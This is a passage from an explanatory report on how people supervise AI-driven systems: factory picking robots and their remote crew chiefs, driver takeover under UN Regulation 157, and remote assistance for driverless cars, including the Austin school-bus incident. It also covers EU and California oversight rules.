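When a person enters the cell, the arm must stop even if no one is paying attention. Cells therefore have safety functions to prevent injuries without relying on human judgement. *Simplified Human-Robot Interaction* (Daniel, Thomessen and Korondi, 2013) gives the example of a cell door that stops the robot's program when someone opens it. The door switch does not depend on the learned policy or its action values, so errors in the policy cannot prevent the stop.

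That independence is weaker when the safety function uses AI. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, mentions autonomous anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect humans. A door switch works the same way for everyone, but a vision system could fail to recognise someone crouching behind a pallet.

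Once the arm has stopped, a person usually has to decide how to resume. A worker who opens the door to free a jammed part might accidentally push the tray three centimetres to the left. If the robot then continues from the middle of its movement, it may close its gripper on nothing or press a part into the wrong hole, but it will probably succeed if it starts the step again with a new camera image. Resuming is therefore also a critical state, created by the automatic stop. The bolting robot described earlier reduces this risk by returning to its last known safe state.

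The worker also has to check that nobody is still inside the cell and that the gripper isn't holding a damaged part. If the cell stops needlessly twenty times a shift, she may start to press "restart" without looking. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) similarly warns that people may ignore automated reports if there are too many or too many are false.

### Why a simple interface can work

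Daniel and colleagues write that the supervisor on a highly automated production line only starts and stops the robot and handles basic errors. A few buttons can cover this work because the robot repeats the same task and most problems fall into a few types. Stopping is also usually safe, so the worker can walk over and look before pressing anything. But stopping can cause trouble if the arm is holding a heavy part with a suction gripper, or if glue sets during the pause.

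The questions can also be about the product instead of the robot. In Plus One Robotics' *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, a remote supervisor receives a picture of an empty blue tote and clicks "Empty", which sends the robot on to the next one. The supervisor used to work in a large fulfilment centre. Someone with that background can tell whether two shrink-wrapped bottles count as one item or two, which the engineer who trained the robot may not know.

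Daniel and colleagues tested how much a simpler interface helps. They asked 16 people aged 18 to 77 to set up a robot to move two workpieces and pack bolts and nuts. With the manufacturer's interface, participants looked up a program number in a manual, loaded the program and, for the packing job, edited three variables. The simplified interface showed pictures of the possible destinations and lists of quantities to choose from. The table gives the average total time participants spent setting up the jobs.

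| Participants | Manufacturer's interface | Simplified interface |
|---|---|---|
| 11 with little or no robotics experience | 616 s | 233 s |
| 5 with more experience | 360 s | 149 s |

People with little or no experience were faster with the simplified interface than experienced people were with the manufacturer's. The benefit was greatest when participants repeated a job. In the results table, setting up the second workpiece took 147 seconds with the manufacturer's interface and 17 with the simplified one, although the discussion gives 127 and 12. The numbering of the tasks suggests that everyone used the manufacturer's interface first, so practice may explain part of the difference. The researchers conclude that inexperienced users gained the most, but both groups cut their time by about 60%.

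The robot had no faults during these tasks, so the times measure how quickly people can give it ordinary work, not how quickly they can recover it from a fault. Fourteen of the 16 participants thought the simplified interface was better for first-time users, but for experienced users only three favored it and eight favored the manufacturer's interface. If an interface hides the robot's variables, a technician called in after the simple options fail can't see them either.

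### Practising the fault first

*Mixed Reality Outperforms Virtual Reality for Remote Error Resolution in Pick-and-Place Tasks* (2025) comes closer to fault recovery. Participants used different interfaces to correct a robot's error remotely. As the title indicates, mixed reality, which combines real and virtual imagery, did better than virtual reality, which is entirely artificial.

Participants first practised on a simplified error with each interface. The test then used three versions of one error that differed only in where the cubes lay. This resembles a factory cell where the worker has cleared the same jam many times, so it is a reasonable test of routine recovery, but it provides little evidence about how workers would handle a fault they had never seen.

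In the shelf experiment by Khanna and colleagues, newcomers who heard only a short request coped well with one type of fault and badly with another. A factory that trains workers on the most common fault should not assume that they can handle other faults.

### Resolving picking exceptions from a distance

Plus One Robotics also sells a service, Yonder, in which remote supervisors called crew chiefs help robots in customers' warehouses. When the robot's vision software cannot identify what to pick with enough confidence, it sends a picture to a crew chief. The crew chief draws a four-cornered outline around the next parcel, and the robot tries to pick it up. Before Yonder, according to the company's *From Human-in-the-Loop to AI-in-the-Loop*, someone had to walk to the cell for every such failure, which took minutes.

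Plus One Robotics' *Our Bet on Human-in-the-Loop Automation* gives figures for a sample of 60 robots belonging to five customers. Crew chiefs intervened in 3.8 million of 250 million picks, or about one in 66, and could correct more than 98% of problems remotely. The service has since grown, and Plus One Robotics (2026) announced in April that its robots had passed two billion successful picks.

A request takes about ten seconds on average, four to send the picture and six for the crew chief to choose a parcel and outline it. The article with the 60-robot sample instead gives a response time of two to five seconds and a stop of five to ten seconds. Either wait is short compared with a walk across a warehouse. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports that one of the company's systems averaged 2,488 picks an hour during an eight-hour public demonstration. At that speed, the system would miss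 about seven parcels during a ten-second stop and 124 during a three-minute walk.

The company says one crew chief can look after 20 or more robots, and its other figures make this plausible. Chief executive Erik Nieves gives a pace of 25 picks a minute for parcel work. At that pace, a robot that needs help with one pick in 66 would call about every 2 minutes 40 seconds. If each call takes six seconds, 20 such robots would keep a crew chief busy about 75% of the time, which leaves a little room for calls that arrive together.

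The savings claims are harder to accept. The company says 300,000 interventions cost $15 million on site and $750,000 remotely, a difference of $47.50 each. At that rate, 3.8 million remote interventions would save about $180 million, but the company says its five customers saved nearly $5 million in 2023. The figures might be consistent if most calls would never have required a visit, or if the figures cover different periods, but the article does not explain the discrepancy.

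All these figures come from a company that sells the service, and crew chiefs are trained staff who do this job all day. Plus One Robotics says on its *Yonder* page that even a seasonal worker can use the software with minimal training. This is believable for outlining a parcel, which takes little more than being able to recognize one, but the company offers no test results to support it.

### Trying to replace the crew chief

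The company has also tested whether AI could answer the robots' requests. With two partners, it collected 6,000 pictures of situations that had confused its robots, along with the outlines crew chiefs had drawn. One model found the objects in each picture, and Google's Gemini chose which one to pick next.

Gemini chose the same object as the crew chief less than 30% of the time, but several parcels may be equally good choices. When expert crew chiefs reviewed Gemini's choices, they considered 80% acceptable. The company compares this with the crew chiefs' own first-attempt success rate of over 95%, although the 80% is based on judgments of pictures rather than actual picks. Gemini took three to seven seconds on average but sometimes as long as 22.

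The company decided not to let the AI direct robots by itself and is exploring a version that suggests an outline for a crew chief to check. This could save time, but the crew chief's job would change from finding a good parcel to noticing a bad suggestion. At 80% accuracy, one suggestion in five needs correcting, which should keep people alert. If the AI improves until only one in a hundred is bad, the crew chief may start approving them all.

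### Faults outside the menu

If a box bursts and scatters its contents across the cell, the robot might pick up each loose item and put it on the conveyor. Every grasp could succeed, but the sorting machine further along handles parcels, not loose items. Nieves says the company does not want its AI to learn this behaviour and removes such cases from the training data. If a policy did treat the loose items as ordinary picks, it would be confident about every grasp, so a monitor that watched only its confidence would not call anyone. The monitor would miss a critical state of the kind that product knowledge helps a worker recognise.

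When wear tears a suction cup, the robot can drop parcel after parcel, and each failure looks as if a difficult parcel caused it. A menu that offers "try again" and "choose another" has the worker respond to each failure separately, when they should be replacing the cup. Plus One Robotics' *Robots work. People rule* describes crew chiefs who recognise such damage and call the maintenance staff. The damage is harder to recognise for someone who sees one picture at a time from twenty robots, so the interface should show how many of a robot's recent picks have failed.

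New products also keep creating exceptions. Nieves expects that a robot trained on every item in a warehouse would work alone for "about two days" before it met a new package or a familiar item in promotional wrapping. Crew chiefs can handle many of these cases remotely because a person can recognise a parcel under unfamiliar wrapping, but physical repairs, such as mending a torn conveyor belt, need someone on site. If 2% of the 60-robot sample's problems also could not be solved through the simple interface, site staff may have had to make as many as 78,000 visits, or about 1,300 per robot.

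Experiments tend to leave out equipment faults. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) aimed to help robots notice their errors from the way people react. Thirty people, most with little experience of robots, worked with a robot on an assembly task and a packing task. The researchers excluded four trials because equipment failed, for example when a language model service went down or a pipe dispenser broke. This was reasonable, since those trials could not answer their question. On a production line, however, the worker would have had to deal with the broken dispenser, and a menu that listed only grasping errors would not have helped her.

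A short menu needs a button that keeps the robot stopped and calls someone who can inspect it. The manager also has to accept the output lost while the robot is stopped. If pressing "try again" is quick and calling a technician leads to complaints about missed targets, the worker will probably press "try again".

### What the rules require

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 revision has one part for the robot and another for the complete application and cell. It also includes guidance, previously published separately, on robots that share a workspace with people. The standard is meant to prevent injuries, so a cell can meet it even if the worker doesn't know which button to press after a jam.

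The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It sets essential requirements for ergonomics, control devices, starting and stopping. As a rule, a stopped machine may restart only when someone deliberately operates a control for that purpose, so closing the cell door should not by itself restart the arm. Where relevant, a machine whose behaviour changes through learning must also communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand.

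The EU's AI Act has specific rules on human oversight for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page covers a supervisor's ability to interpret the system's output, override it, stop the system and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that Article 26(2) requires employers to give supervisors the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An inspector can check that a stop button works much more easily than whether a worker understands the robot's limits, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that clear standards for effective oversight are still lacking.

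The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and changed how these rules apply to machinery. It postpones the AI Act's high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also removes machinery from the products to which those requirements apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. The oversight requirements for high-risk AI in a robot cell will therefore come through machinery law, and EUROGIP notes that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

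The instructions to the Commission cover the section of the AI Act that contains Article 14, so manufacturers should have to design machines that people can oversee. But they omit Article 26, which concerns the training and authority of the people who oversee those machines, in this case line workers. General workplace-safety law may still require training, but the AI Act's specific duty on employers does not carry over.

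Many picking robots may also fall outside the high-risk rules. The Omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component, and its introductory text excludes AI intended only for purposes such as automation or performance optimisation. A policy that chooses the next parcel inside a fenced cell would probably not count as a safety component, because the fence and the door switch protect people. A policy that moves an arm beside a worker might count, since the definition also covers components whose failure endangers someone. Even when a system is not high-risk, employers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

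### Answers to the six questions

For a typical fenced cell, the six questions have fairly favourable answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much time is there to respond? | Seconds or minutes, and a delay mainly costs output |
| Is stopping safe? | Usually, unless the arm is holding something heavy or the process cannot pause |
| How varied are the critical states? | A few types cause most stops, but new packaging and worn equipment keep adding others |
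| What knowledge does a response need? | Product knowledge for common exceptions, and maintenance or robotics skills for many of the rest |
| How many robots does one person watch? | Twenty or more for remote parcel picking, and fewer if she has to walk to each one |
| Whom does an error harm? | Mostly the product and the production schedule, but also workers if a safety function fails or someone restarts the robot too soon |

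## Self-driving cars supervised by drivers and by remote staff

A picking arm can usually stop and wait for the line worker, but a car at 130 km/h covers 36 metres every second, and if it stops in its lane, another car may hit it from behind. The car's supervisor is either an ordinary driver, who sits at the wheel while the car does some or all of the driving, or a remote assistant, who works in an operations centre and responds to requests from driverless cars.

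### Watching constantly or waiting for a request

Many new cars can steer, brake and keep their distance from the car in front while the driver watches the road. UN Regulation 171 calls these features a driver control assistance system and states that the system assists the driver without taking over the whole driving task, so the driver remains responsible. The driver has to notice every critical state, including those the car misses, and may get no alert.

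Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency explains in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* that an automated lane keeping system drives the car in place of the driver on motorway-type roads. The driver can attend to something else, but must take over when the car signals her to. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for these systems. Its first version limited them to 60 km/h, and the amended version allows up to 130 km/h.

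| | Driver assistance | Automated lane keeping | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who drives** | The driver, with the car's help | The car, until the driver takes over | The car |
| **Who has to notice a critical state** | The driver | The car | The car |
| **What happens if the person does not respond** | A hazard that the car has missed may cause a crash | The car tries to reduce the risk, for example by stopping | The car waits, continues or pulls over |

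Regulation 157 also allows the car to drive itself only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between traffic travelling in opposite directions. These limits greatly reduce the variety of critical states. For example, a car that has not learned to stop for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk is much less dangerous on a road where nobody is supposed to walk.

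The first two kinds of system can feel the same to a driver because both hold the lane and adjust the speed. A driver who switches cars could easily believe that the car will alert her when she needs to take over, when she is supposed to be watching all the time.

### A driver who was not watching

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows what can happen when a supervising driver looks away. An Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, and Uber employed a test driver to monitor it from behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk and never classified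 her as a pedestrian. The test driver had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

This was a missed critical state much like the one Huang and colleagues imagined in the same year. The test driver needed no special knowledge to recognise that the car should not hit a person in the road, but she had to be looking. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber, which had reduced the crew from two people to one and rarely checked how well its drivers were paying attention.

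Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring them. A sensor in the steering wheel can detect a hand, and a camera can follow the driver's eyes, but neither measures attention directly. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a message, or look straight ahead while thinking about something else. Monitoring can catch a driver who is staring at her phone, as the one in Tempe was. It is less help when a driver's mind has wandered, which often happens when people watch a system that rarely fails.

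### A takeover, step by step

Suppose an automated lane keeping system is driving a car at 110 km/h while the driver reads the news on the car's display. The car detects roadworks ahead where the lane markings disappear, and requests a takeover.

The car first issues an alert, which United Nations rules call a transition demand. As soon as the alert starts, the car must suspend whatever the driver was reading or watching on its built-in display. This removes one reason to keep looking down, but the rule doesn't cover a phone in the driver's hand.

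Then she looks at the road. She can do this quickly, but at first she sees only traffic. To regain situation awareness, she still has to find the roadworks, notice that her lane is closing and check whether there is room in the next one. She needs to know all this before she can choose well between braking, steering and holding the wheel.

Under Regulation 157, if the driver does not respond to an alert, the car must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre. It must wait at least ten seconds after the alert starts, unless a severe fault forces it to act sooner. At 110 km/h, the car travels 306 metres in ten seconds. If the driver took one second to look up, four to understand the scene and two to act, the car would travel 214 metres in those seven seconds.

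Those figures are invented, and some people will need longer. Most drivers should be faster than the interrupted students in the ship-monitoring experiment, who took about 26 seconds, because driving is a more familiar task. But that result is a reason not to treat a hand on the wheel as proof that the driver is ready. A driver can grab the wheel in a second or two, before she knows why the car alerted her, and swerve into a lane she hasn't checked.

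Stating the cause in the alert could help the driver. In the household-robot experiments by Das and colleagues, people who learned why an action had failed chose the right remedy more often. A driver who reads "Lane closed ahead" would know where to look, which she would not learn from a chime and a picture of a steering wheel. But she has only a few seconds to read the alert, so it has to be much shorter than the explanations that worked in those experiments.

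### When ten seconds are not available

Regulation 157 distinguishes between planned and unplanned events. A planned event, such as reaching the motorway exit where the car has to hand over, is known in advance, so the car can warn the driver early. Unplanned events include bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry, and the car can't give the driver ten seconds' notice of a load that falls 80 metres ahead.

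The regulation leaves the most urgent cases to the car. It speaks of an imminent collision risk when braking at less than 5 metres per second squared (about half the strength of gravity) could not prevent a collision. The car then performs an emergency manoeuvre by itself. For a stationary obstacle, simple physics gives the distance and time at which this applies:

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}, \qquad t = \frac{v}{2a}$$

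Here $v$ is the car's speed, $a$ is the braking rate, $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, and $t$ is the time the car would take to reach it at that speed. At 130 km/h, $d$ is 130 metres and $t$ is 3.6 seconds. At 60 km/h, $d$ is 28 metres and $t$ is 1.7 seconds.

If an obstacle appears six seconds ahead, the collision is not yet imminent by this definition, but the driver will not have her full ten seconds to take over. Regulation 157 requires the active system to manage all situations, including failures, so the car must keep driving safely while she prepares, which here means slowing down. The ten-second period therefore protects her only if the car can handle the road for that long.

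This also limits how useful the criticality scores described earlier would be for triggering a takeover, since they tend to peak too late for a driver who has been reading to do much. A takeover request needs a forecast, such as an estimate that the car will, in 15 seconds, reach a stretch of road it can't handle.

If the driver never responds, the minimum risk manoeuvre may move the car to the hard shoulder or the slowest lane, or stop it in its own lane. Stopping in its own lane is far more dangerous than stopping a fenced robot arm, but still better than driving on without lane markings or an attentive driver.

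### What a remote assistant can do

A driverless car has no driver to ask for help, so when its software can't decide what to do, it can contact an operations centre. In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice, and the car keeps control of its own steering and brakes. A remote driver, by contrast, steers the car from a distance.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Their replies, published in one file that opens with a letter from the self-driving lorry maker Aurora (Interiano (2026), *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*), describe much the same sequence. When the car meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request with a view of its surroundings. In Motional's system, it also sends a proposed plan. The remote assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as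 two lane changes to get around a blocked pickup area. The car then checks whether the manoeuvre is safe at that moment and proceeds only if it is.

Other questions are much simpler. Waymo, the largest robotaxi service covered here, says its agents' tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Agents may use only the tools for which they have passed a test, and they do not watch the cars continuously. The car keeps working while it waits for an answer, and Waymo says it resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent responds.

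*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compares the companies. The next table combines its figures with those in the letters. Delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between car and assistant.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Driving licence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | US | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the car's proposals | US | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
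| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | US, with a few exceptions for staff with disabilities | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | US | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it | US, held for at least three years | Not given |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Philippine for staff there, who are about half the total | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
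| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | US | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla is the exception in letting remote staff steer a car directly, which they can do only if everything else has failed, starting from a standstill and going no faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, to get it onto the shoulder of a fast road. When Waymo replied to Markey, it had never used the tool outside training.

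None of the companies says it requires an engineering degree. May Mobility strongly prefers a degree in a field related to autonomous vehicles, while Tesla looks for people who have worked in ride-hailing. Waymo tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, and retrains all agents every six months. Motional's training takes about 60 days and includes classes, practice on a closed course and supervised work. These assistants are not experts in robotics, but their employers train them far more thoroughly than most drivers prepare to supervise their own cars.

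### How much the delay matters

The office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats the delays as a serious risk. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay must be to make remote assistance dangerous.

At 30 mph, a car travels 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, which is enough to matter to someone steering it. A remote assistant who needs five seconds to look at a picture and answer adds far more delay than the network does, and the car would travel 67 metres in that time. Remote assistance can therefore work only if the car has stopped or can keep driving safely by itself, and a system that meets this condition can tolerate another tenth of a second of delay. Waymo makes a similar argument in its letter and says its requests are not designed to help avoid collisions in real time.

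On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old crossing the road in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A remote agent called the emergency services and then directed the car to the kerb. These actions were useful, but they show the limit of the remote agent's role because they came after the critical state in which the car's own action mattered most.

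Long delays can still do harm if the scene changes before the answer arrives. The companies say their cars check for this. Waymo points to a video in which one of its cars waits before taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter that route.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), posted on 17 February, says about 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for about 43 cars. Each agent may cover fewer cars at a given moment, because some cars are charging or parked. For ordinary questions, the number of cars per agent may be higher, since the 70 include a response team that deals with crashes and emergency services.

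Waymo sends each request to any free agent with the right certification, so no agent has to watch 43 cars in traffic, which one person could not do. A shared pool handles random requests much better than the same number of people working separately. If 50 of the 70 agents were busy on average and any agent could answer any request, standard queueing formulas predict that about one request in 200 would have to wait. If each agent served a fixed group of 43 cars and was just as busy, roughly seven requests in ten would arrive while the agent was already helping another car. The real pool falls somewhere in between, because not every agent can answer every request.

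The staffing figure is weak evidence of how often the cars need help. Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour. If each request took 30 seconds and agents were busy half the time, the 70 agents could answer 4,200 requests an hour, nearly two per ride. But the same number of agents could also be handling far fewer requests and spending much of their time waiting. Waymo says requests per mile have fallen, but like the other six companies it refused to tell Markey how often they occur. Motional gave a partial answer, saying that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. That share could fall without the total falling, so it doesn't show how much help the cars need either.

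The calculation for the shared pool also assumes that requests are unrelated. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco stalled about 1,500 Waymo cars, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese. Emergency responders who tried to reach companies reportedly waited up to 53 minutes. If 70 agents had been on duty and each car had needed one minute of help, the last car would have waited about 21 minutes, even with no requests from other cities. In such an event, a car protects its passengers by stopping, but hundreds of stopped cars can block an ambulance.

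### The question about the school bus

The clearest account of a remote assistant's mistake is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which gives preliminary facts about an incident in Austin, Texas. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on a road with two lanes in each direction and no barrier between them. Its red lights were flashing and its two side stop signs were extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals.

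The first vehicle to stop was an empty Waymo car coming the other way. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car went by, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop signs were still out, and the car behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

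The car detected the critical state. It stopped because something important was unclear and sent a question to a person. The person gave the wrong answer, and the car acted on it. The KnowNo method's guarantee does not cover this kind of human error, which occurred here on a yes-or-no question that needed no knowledge of robots.

In his report, Markey cites the case as evidence against all seven companies' claim that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo wrote that its system can reject suggestions and that it tests this in every software release. Markey asks why the car followed the agent's answer, whether the agent held a US licence, and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information.

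The first of these questions is the most important. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors clearly show a cyclist there, but it is much harder for it to reject the answer to a question it sent because its software could not resolve the situation. Both claims can therefore be true, since Waymo's cars may refuse many dangerous suggestions and still accept a wrong "No" about a bus.

A slow connection is also unlikely to be the cause. According to the NTSB, the bus's signals were on when the car stopped and its stop signs were still out when the car moved off, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly explain the agent's answer. The agent was in Michigan, not overseas, but the NTSB does not say what licence the agent held or what the picture showed. Perhaps the signals were hard to see, or the other cars driving past made it look as if the bus had finished loading.

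### Why one answer may not be enough

An invented example shows how the car could treat such an answer more cautiously. Suppose its software estimates an 80% chance that the bus's signals are active, and agents answer this kind of question correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.95} \approx 0.17$$

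The agent's answer has greatly reduced the estimate, but a one-in-six chance is far too high when children may be crossing. If the agent wrongly says the signals are on, the car only waits a little longer, but if she wrongly says they are off, it may hit a child. The car should therefore need more evidence to drive on than to stay where it is.

The car could ask a second agent. If both agents said "No" and their errors were independent, the chance of active signals would fall to about 1%. But two people looking at the same unclear picture may make the same mistake, so a new picture or another camera angle would probably help more. The car could also wait until the bus moved, which is reasonable for a school bus but would be a poor way to handle every doubtful obstacle.

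### The investigation so far

The January incident was one of many. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin at least 19 times since the start of the school year. Waymo replied that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. The company had recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 for a software update meant to correct this behaviour, so the January incident tested the updated system as well as the agent. Koopman concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully solved the problem. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further case on 25 March.

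The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the January incident, so Markey overstates its progress when he writes in his report that an investigation "found" what happened. The agency has given a specific account of the question and the answer, but these facts are preliminary and it may revise them. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the Austin and Santa Monica cases as ongoing, and Koopman expects the final report on the school buses to take 12 to 24 months.

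### What California will require

California's governor signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. The bill's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), distinguishes two remote jobs. A remote assistant gives a car information or advice, and can set it a new goal or tell it to fall back to a safer state. A remote driver brakes, steers, accelerates or changes gear in real time.

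Only remote drivers have to be in the United States and hold a licence valid for driving in California. According to the law's introductory findings, public safety requires everyone who gives remote input to a moving car to be in the country, and remote assistants must understand California's traffic laws. However, the binding sections impose neither requirement on assistants. Waymo can therefore keep using agents in the Philippines for advice, while Tesla's staff would probably count as remote drivers whenever they steered a car in California.

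Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. One legislative analysis, also titled *SB 1246*, describes a version that required at least one remote worker per three passenger vehicles and applied the same location and licence rules to assistants as to drivers. By May, the ratio was one to five, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026). For a fleet of 3,000 cars, these ratios would require 1,000 or 600 people on duty instead of 70. The Reason Foundation had objected to the bill's rigid rules, including the equal treatment of the two jobs, in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026).

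The final law contains no ratio. It requires companies to have enough staff to respond immediately whenever a car or an official requests remote support, except during telecommunications failures outside their control. They must also have enough network capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions they plan for. This is probably a better rule than a fixed ratio, because the staff a fleet needs depends on how often its cars ask for help and how long each answer takes. But it is harder to check, because the law does not explicitly require companies to report how often their cars request assistance. The quarterly records cover emergencies, obstructions and the response times of technicians sent to the scene.

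Those technicians handle problems that advice cannot fix. The law requires a company to send one immediately when a car is blocking traffic or an emergency official asks for help. A city or county can seek up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after such a request.

None of these rules would clearly have prevented the mistake in Austin. The agent was already in the United States and answered the car's query. The law doesn't set how accurate an assistant's answers must be, or when a car should request a second answer.

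### Answers to the six questions

The two supervisors face different versions of the same problem:

| Question | Driver in the car | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| How much time is there to respond? | Possibly none with driver assistance, and usually at least ten seconds after a takeover request under Regulation 157 | Seconds or minutes if the car has stopped safely, but too little to prevent a sudden collision |
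| Is stopping safe? | Often not, especially in a motorway lane | Usually safer at low speed, but the car may block traffic or an ambulance |
| How varied are the critical states? | Extremely varied on ordinary roads, less so on motorways | Extremely varied, because the car asks mainly about unusual or unclear situations |
| What knowledge does a response need? | How to drive, and what the car is likely to miss | Local traffic law, how to read the car's pictures and what the car will do with an answer |
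| How many robots does one person watch? | One | None continuously, but at Waymo each agent on duty corresponds to about 43 cars |
| Whom does an error harm? | Passengers and other road users | The same people, and anyone waiting for help behind a stopped car |

A driving licence covers only part of the knowledge in the fourth row. The driving test checks whether a person can control a car and knows the rules of the road, but not whether she knows which pedestrians her car's software may fail to detect, or can take over a moving car partway through a manoeuvre she did not start.

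Markey's report is right that a foreign licence doesn't prove a remote assistant knows US traffic law, but a Michigan licence doesn't prove knowledge of Texas rules either, and someone who knows the rule can still miss a flashing light in a picture. Five other vehicles passed that bus in Austin, presumably with licensed drivers. The training that remote assistants receive is more relevant to the job than a licence, particularly if it includes difficult pictures from real incidents. Motional spends about 60 days preparing its agents, whereas someone who buys a car with driver assistance can start using it the same day.
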